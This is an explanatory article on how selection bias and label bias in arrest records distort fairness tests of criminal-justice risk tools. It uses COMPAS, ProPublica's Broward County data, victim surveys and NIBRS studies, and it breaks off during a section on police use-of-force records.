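# Selection bias in arrest data and the fairness of risk tools

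## Who is in the data, and how fairness is measured

In criminal justice, a risk tool (or "risk assessment instrument" in the research literature) is a scoring method that estimates how likely a person is to commit a crime, miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges in many parts of the United States see these scores when they decide on bail, and in some states when they sentence people. Parole boards also use them. Someone can lose their liberty because of a high score, so journalists, academics and the companies that sell the tools have tested whether the scores are fair to different racial groups.

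Those tests usually rely on the scored population, meaning the people a tool has scored or whose records were used to test it. Most of them are in the records because police arrested or stopped them. The full population is everyone police could have arrested or stopped, including the people they never did. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people in the data differ systematically from the people one wants to draw conclusions about. It can make a tool look fairer or less fair than it would in the full population.

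The best-known dispute over fairness concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk tool from Northpointe, now called Equivant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied it, and researchers still argue over the case.

### From an offence to a rearrest

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that opened the dispute, describes the arrest of Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman in Coral Springs, Florida. In 2014 she and a friend picked up a child's unlocked bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and tried to ride them down the street. They dropped them when a woman ran after them, but a neighbour had already called the police, who arrested both on charges of burglary and petty theft. At the jail, COMPAS gave Borden a score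 of 8 out of 10, which counts as high risk. She was not charged again over the next two years. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, had scored 3 after shoplifting $86 worth of tools. He later went to prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

Without the neighbour's call, Borden would probably not have met an officer that day, and COMPAS would not have scored her for it. Most offences are never reported to police. The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks a large sample of households about crimes against them, whether or not anyone told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes were reported to police that year. The share was 75% for stolen motor vehicles and 25% for most other thefts. The estimated number of offences also depends on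 how the survey asks about them. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives results from a redesigned questionnaire, which found 104.6 of these other thefts per 1,000 households in 2024. The old questionnaire found 79.3 for the same year.

Many reported crimes do not lead to an arrest. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025. Police clear a crime when they arrest someone for it or close the case by "exceptional means", for instance because the suspect has died.

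Multiplying the share of offences reported by the share cleared gives a rough probability that an offence leads to an arrest. This is about 5% for property crime and about 29% for violent crime excluding simple assault, where 60% of offences were reported to police. These estimates are crude but give the order of magnitude. The survey covers crimes against people and households in 2024, while the FBI's figures are for 2025 and include thefts from shops, and neither source counts drug offences.

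If each offence carries an independent 5% chance of arrest, someone who commits ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being arrested at least once. Compared with everyone who breaks the law, arrested people therefore include a larger share of frequent offenders and of people whose offences police detect more easily.

In ProPublica's data from Broward County, 69% of defendants answered the COMPAS questionnaire on the day they went to jail or the day after, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). The county uses the score mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. This decision means more information is missing, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) discusses this as the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome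 is visible only for people who received a certain decision, here release. Judges may never release some kinds of defendant. For such a group, an analyst has to extrapolate from other defendants or assume that everyone in the group would have offended, and Mitchell and colleagues distrust both solutions.

The available national figures on detention are old. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Pretrial Release and Detention Statistics* reports that 43% of felony defendants in the 75 most populous counties stayed in custody until their cases ended, a figure for May 2004. A longer series from the Bureau, covering 1990 to 2004, similarly shows that about three in five were released before their cases ended. These figures exclude misdemeanours, which are less serious.

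If a released defendant commits another crime, it appears in the data only if someone reports it and police make an arrest. Rearrest, a new recorded arrest, therefore differs from reoffence, a new crime whether or not it leads to an arrest. A hidden reoffender is a person who commits a new crime but is not arrested for it, and so is counted as someone who did not reoffend. Police also sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, who are then counted as reoffenders.

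### ProPublica's study and its table

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists tested the tool. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and searched the county's court records up to April 1, 2016 for later cases under the same name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong. The outcome they measured was a new arrest within two years, a definition taken from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count.

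For the comparison of errors ProPublica used 7,214 defendants, after removing people with less than two years of follow-up. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated medium and high together as a prediction of rearrest. Setting prediction against outcome gives a two-by-two table:

| | Rated low risk (1–4) | Rated higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
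| No new arrest | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| New arrest | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not have the bad outcome but were flagged as high risk, here 1,282 out of 3,963, or 32%. The false negative rate is the share of people who had the bad outcome but were rated low risk, here 1,216 out of 3,251, or 37%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who went on to have the bad outcome, here 2,035 out of 3,317, or 61%.

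Calibration applies to the whole scale of scores and requires no cut-off. A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the bad outcome equally often in every group, so that a 7 means the same for a Black defendant as for a white one. Some definitions also require that the score, read as a probability, match the actual frequency. Calibration is closely related to equal positive predictive values but does not guarantee them. If the flagged members of one group mostly score 9 or 10 and those of another mostly score 5 or 6, the first group will have the higher positive predictive value even if the tool is perfectly calibrated.

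Split by race, ProPublica's counts look like this:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labeled high-risk, and among those with a new arrest, white people were much more likely than Black people to have been labeled low-risk. ProPublica based its charge of bias on these two gaps. It also fitted a regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later rearrest, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

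### The developer's reply, and why both could be right

Northpointe pointed to the bottom row of the table, which shows that a high-risk label was about as reliable for one race as for the other. In the company's view, a fair prediction requires this. A separate group of criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, tested COMPAS for calibration and found that it passed. ProPublica's own figures also show similar overall accuracy for both races. When only one of two defendants had a new arrest, the score ranked that defendant as the higher risk about 62% of the time in both groups.

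The two sets of figures are compatible because the groups had different base rates, that is, different shares of people with a new arrest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote down the equation that links them. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

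This follows from the table alone. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different p, their false positive rates cannot be equal. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for both races in Broward County, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, only because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest.

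In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version for scores without a cut-off. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the bad outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even if the conditions hold only approximately, the data must come close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a judge's own estimates.

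This arithmetic does not determine which measure matters. Chouldechova argues for error rates because of their consequences. If a high-risk label brings a longer sentence, the gap in average sentence between Black and white people with no new arrest equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a label that added twelve months would lengthen the Black group's average sentence by two and a half months more than the white group's. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, replies that unequal false positive rates do not show unfairness. To equalise them under a calibrated score, a court would have to set a lower risk threshold for detaining white defendants, and so detain some of them while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long rejects this measure as a way to judge whether the use of COMPAS is fair, without concluding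 that it is fair. His argument depends on the score being calibrated to something that justifies detention, and he notes that the tool has data only on rearrest.

### What both sides took as given

ProPublica's false positive rates and Northpointe's predictive values include only people who had been arrested and had completed a COMPAS questionnaire. They exclude a Broward resident who stole a bicycle on a street where nobody called the police, as well as a resident who broke no law and never met an officer.

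Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's data that shows how much the make-up of a file can matter. People scored after April 1, 2014 could not have had two years of follow-up when data collection ended. ProPublica rightly dropped those with no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the positive predictive value also falls. The false positive rate does not change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changes. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the base rates and predictive values in the tables above are too high. An outsider with the original records could find and correct this error because it occurred within the scored population. Selection by police cannot be corrected in the same way, because nobody has a list of the people whom police might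 have arrested but did not.

Both sides also used new arrests to measure reoffending. The 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest include an unknown number who reoffended but were not arrested, and every false positive rate in the dispute has one of those two numbers as its denominator. Chouldechova acknowledged in 2017 that empirical tests of fairness "may be misleading" if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

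In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the common view that making COMPAS fairer must make it less accurate. They argue that this view defines accuracy as agreement with rearrest records, which magnify racial disparities. They add that reliable figures exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. This is a little too strong, since victim surveys count offences that never reached the police. But those surveys could not be used to identify which of the 7,214 defendants committed a new crime.

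Computer scientists who test new methods on the ProPublica file have also grown uneasy about the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, warns that an algorithm's true fairness may differ significantly from what biased data show. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists Bao and colleagues' objections to the COMPAS data and presents its own COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work. Criticism of the data often conflates two of those objections, which are different in kind.

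One question is whether the people scored represent the full population. Knowing everything the 7,214 defendants did after their release would not answer it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a model can meet a fairness criterion among the people it scores even if the process that brought them there was unfair. Selective labels raise the same question at a later stage, because released defendants may not represent everyone arrested.

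The other question is whether rearrest is an accurate measure of reoffending. Data on every resident of Broward County would not answer it if they recorded only arrests. Systematic error in the recorded outcome is called label bias, and it can distort a fairness test even when nobody is missing from the data. The two problems often have a common cause. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, more of its residents enter the scored population, and more of their later offences lead to rearrest.

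## How the chance of arrest differs by race, offence and place

Arrest probability is the chance that an offence, once committed, leads to an arrest. A low arrest probability does not by itself make arrest data misleading about race. If police made an arrest for one offence in twenty, whoever committed it, arrests would greatly undercount crime but would still show the right ratio between groups. The trouble starts when the probability differs between groups. For any one type of offence,

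Black arrests / white arrests = (Black offences / white offences) × (Black arrest probability / white arrest probability).

Police records supply the arrest figures. To work out the chance of arrest, researchers also need a count of offences that does not depend on anyone having been arrested. They get it from victims, offenders or police reports of crimes, but each source is incomplete.

### Counting offences that led to no arrest

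In the National Crime Victimization Survey, victims describe the people who attacked or robbed them, including their apparent race. Analysts can compare those descriptions with the people police arrested. This works only if the victim saw the offender and can be interviewed, which rules out murder, drug offences and most thefts. Beck (2021) reports in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* that victims could give the offender's race or ethnicity in 86% of violent incidents. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used the survey's arrest rates to simulate unrecorded crimes in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. For property offences, they had to discard every case in which the offender's characteristics were unknown.

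For offences without a victim, researchers mostly rely on the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a yearly US survey of self-reported behaviour. Some respondents conceal drug use. The survey also tends to give a rate per person, not per offence. Zilka and colleagues, for example, used it to calculate the share of people admitting to an offence in the past year who were also arrested. Someone who drove drunk twenty times that year counts the same as someone who did it once, so a group that offends more often could show a higher arrest rate even if each offence carried the same risk of arrest.

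Police incident reports are far more numerous than survey answers and show differences between cities. Many US police agencies send them to the FBI through the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which records the victim, the offender, the circumstances and whether police made an arrest. NIBRS omits crimes that nobody reported, so its arrest rates are probably too high for crime as a whole. The rates may also be too high in some places, because an agency that fails to submit incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime.

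### Drug offences and drunk driving

The evidence that arrests overstate Black people's share of offending is strongest for drugs. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, compared police incidents from 2017 to 2019 with days of marijuana use. They estimated each county's days of use by multiplying the number of people with each combination of race, sex, age and poverty status by that group's average in the national survey. They then divided recorded incidents by estimated days of use to get an enforcement rate for each race. The Black rate was more than twice the white rate in 1,494 of 2,083 counties (72%), and more than five times as high in 734. It was less than 0.8 times the white rate in only 38.

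Part of this gap comes from where people buy and use the drug, which affects how visible they are to police. Among men aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, 35% of Black users had last bought marijuana in public, against 20% of white users. Black users also bought more often and were more likely to buy from a stranger. When Butcher and colleagues counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above two fell to 574, or 28%, but a good deal of the disparity remained. How much of the gap comes from visibility matters more for judging the police than for judging a risk tool, since someone who smokes outdoors is more likely to be rearrested than someone who smokes as often indoors.

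These county figures are less exact than they look, because the method assumes that people of the same race, age, sex and poverty status use marijuana equally often everywhere. An unusual local pattern of use would therefore look like unusual policing. The racial disparity grew in most counties over the decade to 2019, and it grew most in states that legalised marijuana, because recorded incidents fell faster for white people.

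Evidence on drunk driving is less consistent. *Trends and disparities in alcohol-DWI license suspensions by suspension duration*, a study of North Carolina, cites a 2015 analysis by Jewett and colleagues in which similar percentages of white, Black and Hispanic adults reported driving after drinking too much. *Focus On*, a review of ethnicity and the harms of drinking, reports that Native Americans and Hispanic people have a higher risk of alcohol-impaired driving and fatal crashes than other minorities. Zilka and colleagues found higher arrest rates for Black and Hispanic men among people who admitted to drug offences or drunk driving in the national survey.

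The best-known study of drug records within one city is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), on Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents whose characteristics match the city's census. They used the 2011 drug survey to estimate the number of drug users in each grid square, then compared the estimates with 2010 police records of drug crime. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, varying mainly with population density. But recorded drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

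That often-quoted figure of 200 is not a ratio of arrest probabilities. The survey estimates count users, while police records also cover dealing, which may well cluster on certain streets. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum states a further assumption, that users commit drug crimes where they live. Because the estimates apply national rates to local demographics, they could hardly have revealed a real concentration of drug use. The article calls the police data arrests, but HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that they were a version of the department's crime reports, described more simply for a general audience. Even so, a gap that large is difficult to attribute to drug use alone.

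Records of this kind can also lead to more records like them. Lum and Isaac ran the Oakland data through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold software for forecasting where crime would occur. The algorithm would have sent patrols to places already over-represented in the records, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm predicted an increasingly high concentration of crime in the places it had already picked. The simulation shows how such a feedback loop would work but does not measure its strength in practice, because the 20% was an assumption and, as The Markup (2021) pointed out, the study used no actual PredPol predictions.

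### Violent offences

Police usually learn of a violent crime from a victim or witness and have less discretion over whether to act, so arrests might follow offending more closely. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 3.5 million incidents that police recorded between 2007 and 2016 in the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. Fogliato and colleagues kept incidents with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white, and dropped cases closed by exceptional means. The last column of the table gives the average difference between white and Black arrest rates within states.

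| Offence | Incidents | Offenders who were Black | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 52% | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 31% | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 76% | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 46% | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 39% | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

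For every offence, police arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern for marijuana. The gap was small for murder and rape and large for robbery and assault. Arrest rates also varied with the victim's race. Police made an arrest in 62% of aggravated assaults where both people were white, 51% where one was Black and the other white, and 43% where both were Black.

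Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest for 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups shrinks, disappears or reverses once the data are divided into parts.

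In Michigan, the difference between Detroit and the rest of the state accounts for a little over half of the racial gap in arrest rates for simple assault. The arrest rate was 20% in Detroit and 43% elsewhere, and Detroit had 36% of the state's incidents with a Black offender but 2% of those with a white one. If Black and white offenders had been arrested at the same rate within each area, the statewide rate would have been about 35% for Black offenders (0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 43) and about 43% for white offenders (0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 43). That is a gap of 8 points, compared with an actual gap of 14. Differences among Michigan's other towns probably explain some of the remainder, but across the 16 states Fogliato and colleagues still found generally higher arrest rates for white offenders within individual police agencies.

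Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates, but the data do not establish why. One explanation, which criminologists call benign neglect, is that police put less effort into less serious crimes when the victims are Black. Another is that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods trust the police less and are less willing to help them. However, the share of cases closed because a victim refused to cooperate did not differ by race, which may count against this explanation. Differences in record-keeping or the law could also contribute. For example, some places require an arrest for domestic violence, which accounts for some of the simple assaults.

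### Why the effect of race changes with the sample

Fogliato and colleagues also asked whether the circumstances of the crimes explained the gap. For each offence they fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the odds of arrest from many features at once. These included the age, sex and race of the offender and victim, whether they knew each other, injuries, weapons, the time and place, and the characteristics of the police agency. With all of these held constant, the odds of arrest were 27% higher for white offenders than for Black offenders in robberies, but only 3% to 4% higher in assaults. For rape and murder the difference was not statistically significant.

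Other features mattered more. The odds of arrest were 56% lower for a robber who was a stranger to the victim than for one the victim knew. For simple assault, the odds were about 44% lower in an agency where 80% of violent offenders were Black than in one where 20% were.

Using a single coefficient for race means assuming that race changes the odds of arrest by the same factor in every kind of incident. Suppose that being white raises the log-odds of arrest by 0.1 when the victim is white and lowers them by 0.1 when the victim is Black. A single coefficient would then be roughly the average of the two effects, weighted by the mix of victims. It would be about +0.03 with 34% Black victims, the share in these data, and about −0.06 in a city where 80% of victims are Black. Neither number would match the effect in any actual incident, and two researchers with different samples could report opposite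 effects of race even though the pattern was the same in both.

Fogliato and colleagues checked whether the model was correctly specified by splitting the incidents by one feature at a time and refitting the model within each part. If it was, the race coefficient should have stayed roughly the same, but it varied. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this association weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. For assault, it was weak or negative in agencies where nearly all offenders were of one race, and positive in more mixed ones. It was strong for middle-aged offenders and weak for the young and the old. They concluded that the model supports no causal claim about the effect of race.

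Fogliato and colleagues describe a similar reversal in an earlier study by Lantz and Wenger, who found that incidents with Black offenders were less likely to end in arrest. But in crimes that Black and white people had committed together, the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparing partners in the same crime holds the place, victim and police agency constant, which a regression can do only imperfectly.

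A suspect's prior record can also alter the result. NIBRS has no identifier for individual offenders, so researchers cannot use it to look up earlier arrests. When Stolzenberg (2020) controlled for prior record, the general link between a suspect's race and arrest disappeared, but Black suspects with a record whose victims were white were almost three times as likely to be arrested. However, a prior record is itself a product of past arrests. If police were more likely to arrest Black suspects in earlier years, controlling for prior record will hide part of the disparity it is meant to isolate.

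### The case for using violent arrests

Because drug arrests depend heavily on where police look, some researchers test risk tools only against new arrests for violence. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, did this for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool for people under federal supervision after a conviction. They called violent arrest "the most unbiased criterion available" and gave three reasons. First, victims' descriptions of offenders show about the same racial differences as arrest records. Second, so do people's own reports of serious and violent offending. Third, when a risk factor such as a drug problem changes, the person's likelihood of rearrest changes too, which suggests that arrests reflect real behaviour.

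The third reason is the weakest, because arrests could track behaviour in both groups even if police caught offenders in one group more often. Fogliato and colleagues caution that self-reports come mainly from studies of young people in particular places, and may not hold for older offenders elsewhere. The case therefore depends mostly on victims' descriptions. Fogliato and colleagues cite Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein, who concluded in 2018 that arrests for violent crime could be an almost unbiased measure of involvement in crime.

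Beck, a statistician at the Bureau of Justice Statistics, later published the comparison for 2018. It covers rape, robbery and assault:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offenders, as victims described them | 52.2% | 28.9% | 14.2% |
| Offenders in incidents reported to police | 48.3% | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| People arrested | 45.9% | 33.0% | 17.6% |

Black people made up 34.9% of offenders in reported violent incidents and 33.0% of people arrested for violent crimes. The two figures are also close for white people. When Beck excluded simple assault, he found no statistically significant difference between offenders and arrestees for either race. The evidence does not suggest that, at the national level, police arrest Black people for violent crimes far out of proportion to their offending. This gives considerable support to using arrests for violent crime as a measure of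 offending, in sharp contrast to the marijuana figures.

The rows also give estimates of each group's relative chance of arrest. Dividing each group's share of arrests by its share of offenders in reported incidents gives 0.95 for both Black and white people, so once police knew of a crime, the two groups had about the same chance of arrest. Dividing by the share of all offenders gives 1.14 for Black people and 0.88 for white people, a ratio of 1.3. On these figures, a violent offence was about 30% more likely to lead to an arrest if the offender was Black, entirely because victims and witnesses reported those offences more often. The estimate is uncertain because the difference between Black people's share of all offenders and their share of arrestees is within the survey's margin of error. But it shows why incident reports and victim surveys can lead to different conclusions. Fogliato and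 colleagues start from crimes police already know about, so they cannot detect any disparity in the decision to call the police.

The shares match less closely for Hispanic people, who were 12.6% of offenders in reported incidents but 17.6% of arrestees. Excluding simple assault, the figures are 12.0% and 21.4%. Victims did not know whether the attacker was Hispanic in 9% of incidents with one offender and 12% of those with several, which may explain some of the gap. NIBRS data cannot settle the matter, because the ethnicity field is often empty and police mostly record Hispanic people as white. The claim that violent arrests are racially unbiased has therefore been tested mainly for Black and white people.

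The chance of arrest in a particular place can also differ from the national average. Shares can be equal across the country even if the probability of arrest is low in Memphis and high in Nashville, and courts apply risk tools locally. If a developer trained a tool on violent rearrests from both cities, people in Memphis would seem less likely to reoffend than they are, because police there arrest a smaller share of those who do. Most of the people whose risk was understated would be Black. The usual concern is the opposite, that arrest data make Black defendants look more dangerous than they are. Understating risk could also leave their neighbours, who are often the victims, less protected.

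The chance of arrest also varies between violent offences. About a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, compared with more than half of aggravated assaults, so a tool that predicts any violent arrest will tend to underestimate the risk posed by people likely to commit rape. The chance also varies between offenders. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one, so their records understate how many crimes they have committed.

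Restricting the outcome to violence also leaves much less data for comparing groups. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's sample, 27% of people had a new arrest of any kind, but only 7% had one for violence. The rates for any arrest were 31% for Black people and 24% for white people, and the rates for violent arrest were 9% and 6%, so the relative gap was larger for violence. That could reflect a real difference in violent offending, a difference in the probability of arrest, or both, and arrest data alone cannot separate them.

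There is less evidence on property crime because victims seldom see the thief. *One in Five*, by the Sentencing Project, a group that campaigns against mass imprisonment, accepts that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes. A tool that predicts any new arrest counts all these offences together. The drug arrests it counts probably overstate Black defendants' reoffending relative to white defendants', while the assault arrests may understate it in cities like Memphis and Detroit. The net error depends on the local mix of crimes and on how police handle each type.

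In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review the large literature on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime. They note that most tests of risk tools still treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, and that few researchers have tried to measure the resulting bias in the tools.

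## How studying only arrested people changes the measured disparity

When police arrest one group more readily than another, they change how many of that group's members a court scores, and for what kinds of offence. This affects the false positive rate, because its denominator includes only arrested people who did not reoffend. A group can therefore have a lower false positive rate simply because police arrested more of its low-risk members.

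### A denominator made by police

Imagine two groups of 10,000 residents in a place where a court gives a risk score to everyone the police arrest. Suppose also that an auditor knows for certain who will reoffend, so that label bias doesn't affect the example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Arrested people who will not reoffend | 200 | 450 |
| Number of these the tool flags | 60 | 90 |
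| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all residents | 0.6% | 0.9% |

From the court's records, the auditor would conclude that the tool treats group B better. But a resident of B is one and a half times as likely as a resident of A to be arrested and wrongly flagged. The two results are connected by a multiplication:

wrongly flagged / residents = (arrested people who will not reoffend / residents) × false positive rate.

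Among people who will not reoffend, the share who are both arrested and wrongly flagged is 0.6% in group A (2% × 30%) and 0.9% in group B (4.5% × 20%). B's false positive rate is two-thirds of A's, but police arrest 2.25 times as large a share of B's members who will not reoffend. With these false positive rates, the auditor's conclusion would reverse whenever B's arrest rate among such people is more than 1.5 times A's.

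Group B could have reached these numbers as follows. As in group A, police arrest 200 people and the tool flags 60 of them. Police then arrest another 250 people for minor offences, and the tool flags 30 of them, or 12%. The group's false positive rate drops from 30% to 20%, although the scores of the original 200 people haven't changed. Thirty more people now have a wrong high-risk label, and the other 220 have an arrest on their record.

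Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a simpler case. Prosecutors begin to enforce laws against minor drug crimes, and most of the people affected are Black. The newly arrested people are unlikely to commit violence, so judges release them before trial. The number of Black defendants judges detain needlessly stays the same, while the number who do not reoffend rises. The false positive rate for Black defendants therefore falls, even though the policy has arguably harmed Black people.

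ProPublica's Broward County data from 2013 and 2014 show how large this effect could be. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants. If police had arrested about 1,640 more Black residents for minor offences, and all of them had received low scores and had no new arrest, the Black false positive rate would have been 23% (805 of 3,435). The gap in false positive rates would have disappeared without any change to COMPAS or to existing scores. The false negative rate and the positive predictive value would have stayed the same, because the extra people were neither flagged nor rearrested.

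Corbett-Davies and Goel use the drug case in a broader argument against comparing error rates. Like Long, they hold that unequal false positive rates do not show unfairness. A higher rate could mean that the court set a lower threshold for that group, which would be discrimination, or that more of the group's members are high-risk. This problem is called infra-marginality. The rate averages over people far from the threshold, while discrimination concerns how the court treats people close to it. Enforcement policy can change the mix of high-risk and low-risk defendants even if nobody's behaviour changes.

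They also found that worse predictions can lower a group's false positive rate. Using the Broward data, they built a model of violent rearrest and gradually made its scores for Black defendants less accurate by averaging the scores of high-risk and low-risk people. The Black and white false positive rates became equal only when the model ranked Black defendants barely better than chance. A fall in the false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a group is being treated better, unless the auditor also knows how the scores and arrests changed.

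### Why calibration can survive the same change

If police arrest more people who will get low scores, there are more people at those scores, but the share who reoffend need not change, and calibration depends only on that share. Here is an invented group before and after police make 1,000 extra arrests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low score: people, and share who reoffend | 1,000, 20% | 2,000, 20% |
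| High score: people, and share who reoffend | 500, 60% | 500, 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% (200 of 1,000) | 11% (200 of 1,800) |
| False negative rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 57% (400 of 700) |

A low score means a 20% risk and a high score means a 60% risk in both columns, so if the tool was calibrated before, it still is. But the false positive rate has nearly halved, and the false negative rate has risen by 17 percentage points.

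This works only if the newly arrested people reoffend as often as others in their group with the same score. If only 10% of these 1,000 people reoffended, the rate among people with low scores would drop to 15%. The tool would then overstate risk for this group's low scorers compared with those of a group whose policing had not changed. In general, calibration carries over from one set of people to another when, within each group and at each score, whether a person was arrested is unrelated to their chance of reoffending. This condition is more plausible for a tool that uses the current charge than for one that does not.

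Calibration is therefore less sensitive to arrest policy than error rates are, but for the same reason, checking it would not reveal the harm in the drug example. Calibrated scores can also be used unfairly in other ways. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by postal district. If Black and white applicants from the same district default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away Black applicants who would have repaid.

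### Arrest as a common effect

Restricting a study to arrested people affects causal inference as well as counting, because it can make race and behaviour appear related when they are not.

Suppose police officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people. In each group, 100 are committing an assault and 900 are jaywalking, so behaviour is unrelated to race. The officers stop everyone committing an assault. They ignore white jaywalkers but stop a third of Black jaywalkers. Their records contain 100 white people, all stopped for assault, and 400 Black people, 100 stopped for assault and 300 for jaywalking. Anyone who studied only these records would see a strong link between being white and being violent.

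Statisticians call being stopped a collider, because race and behaviour both affect it. Among people who were stopped, white people are more likely to have done something serious, since officers would otherwise not have stopped them. Controlling for the neighbourhood or the time of day would not remove this link between race and behaviour. A researcher would need to know what each person was doing, and police records often describe that poorly.

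For a risk tool, the relevant behaviour is whatever predicts reoffending. If officers need less reason to arrest Black people, arrested Black people will on average pose a lower risk than arrested white people, even if the two groups pose the same risk in the full population. The opposite happens if officers ignore minor offences in Black neighbourhoods and arrest people only for serious ones. Black defendants in Broward County had more new arrests than white defendants, but that does not show which kind of selection took place, because label bias and real differences in offending also affect these figures.

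### Police records and the use of force

Many studies of police violence use records of stops to test whether officers used force more often against Black people than against white people in similar circumstances. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that such studies will understate discrimination if officers also discriminate in deciding whom to stop.

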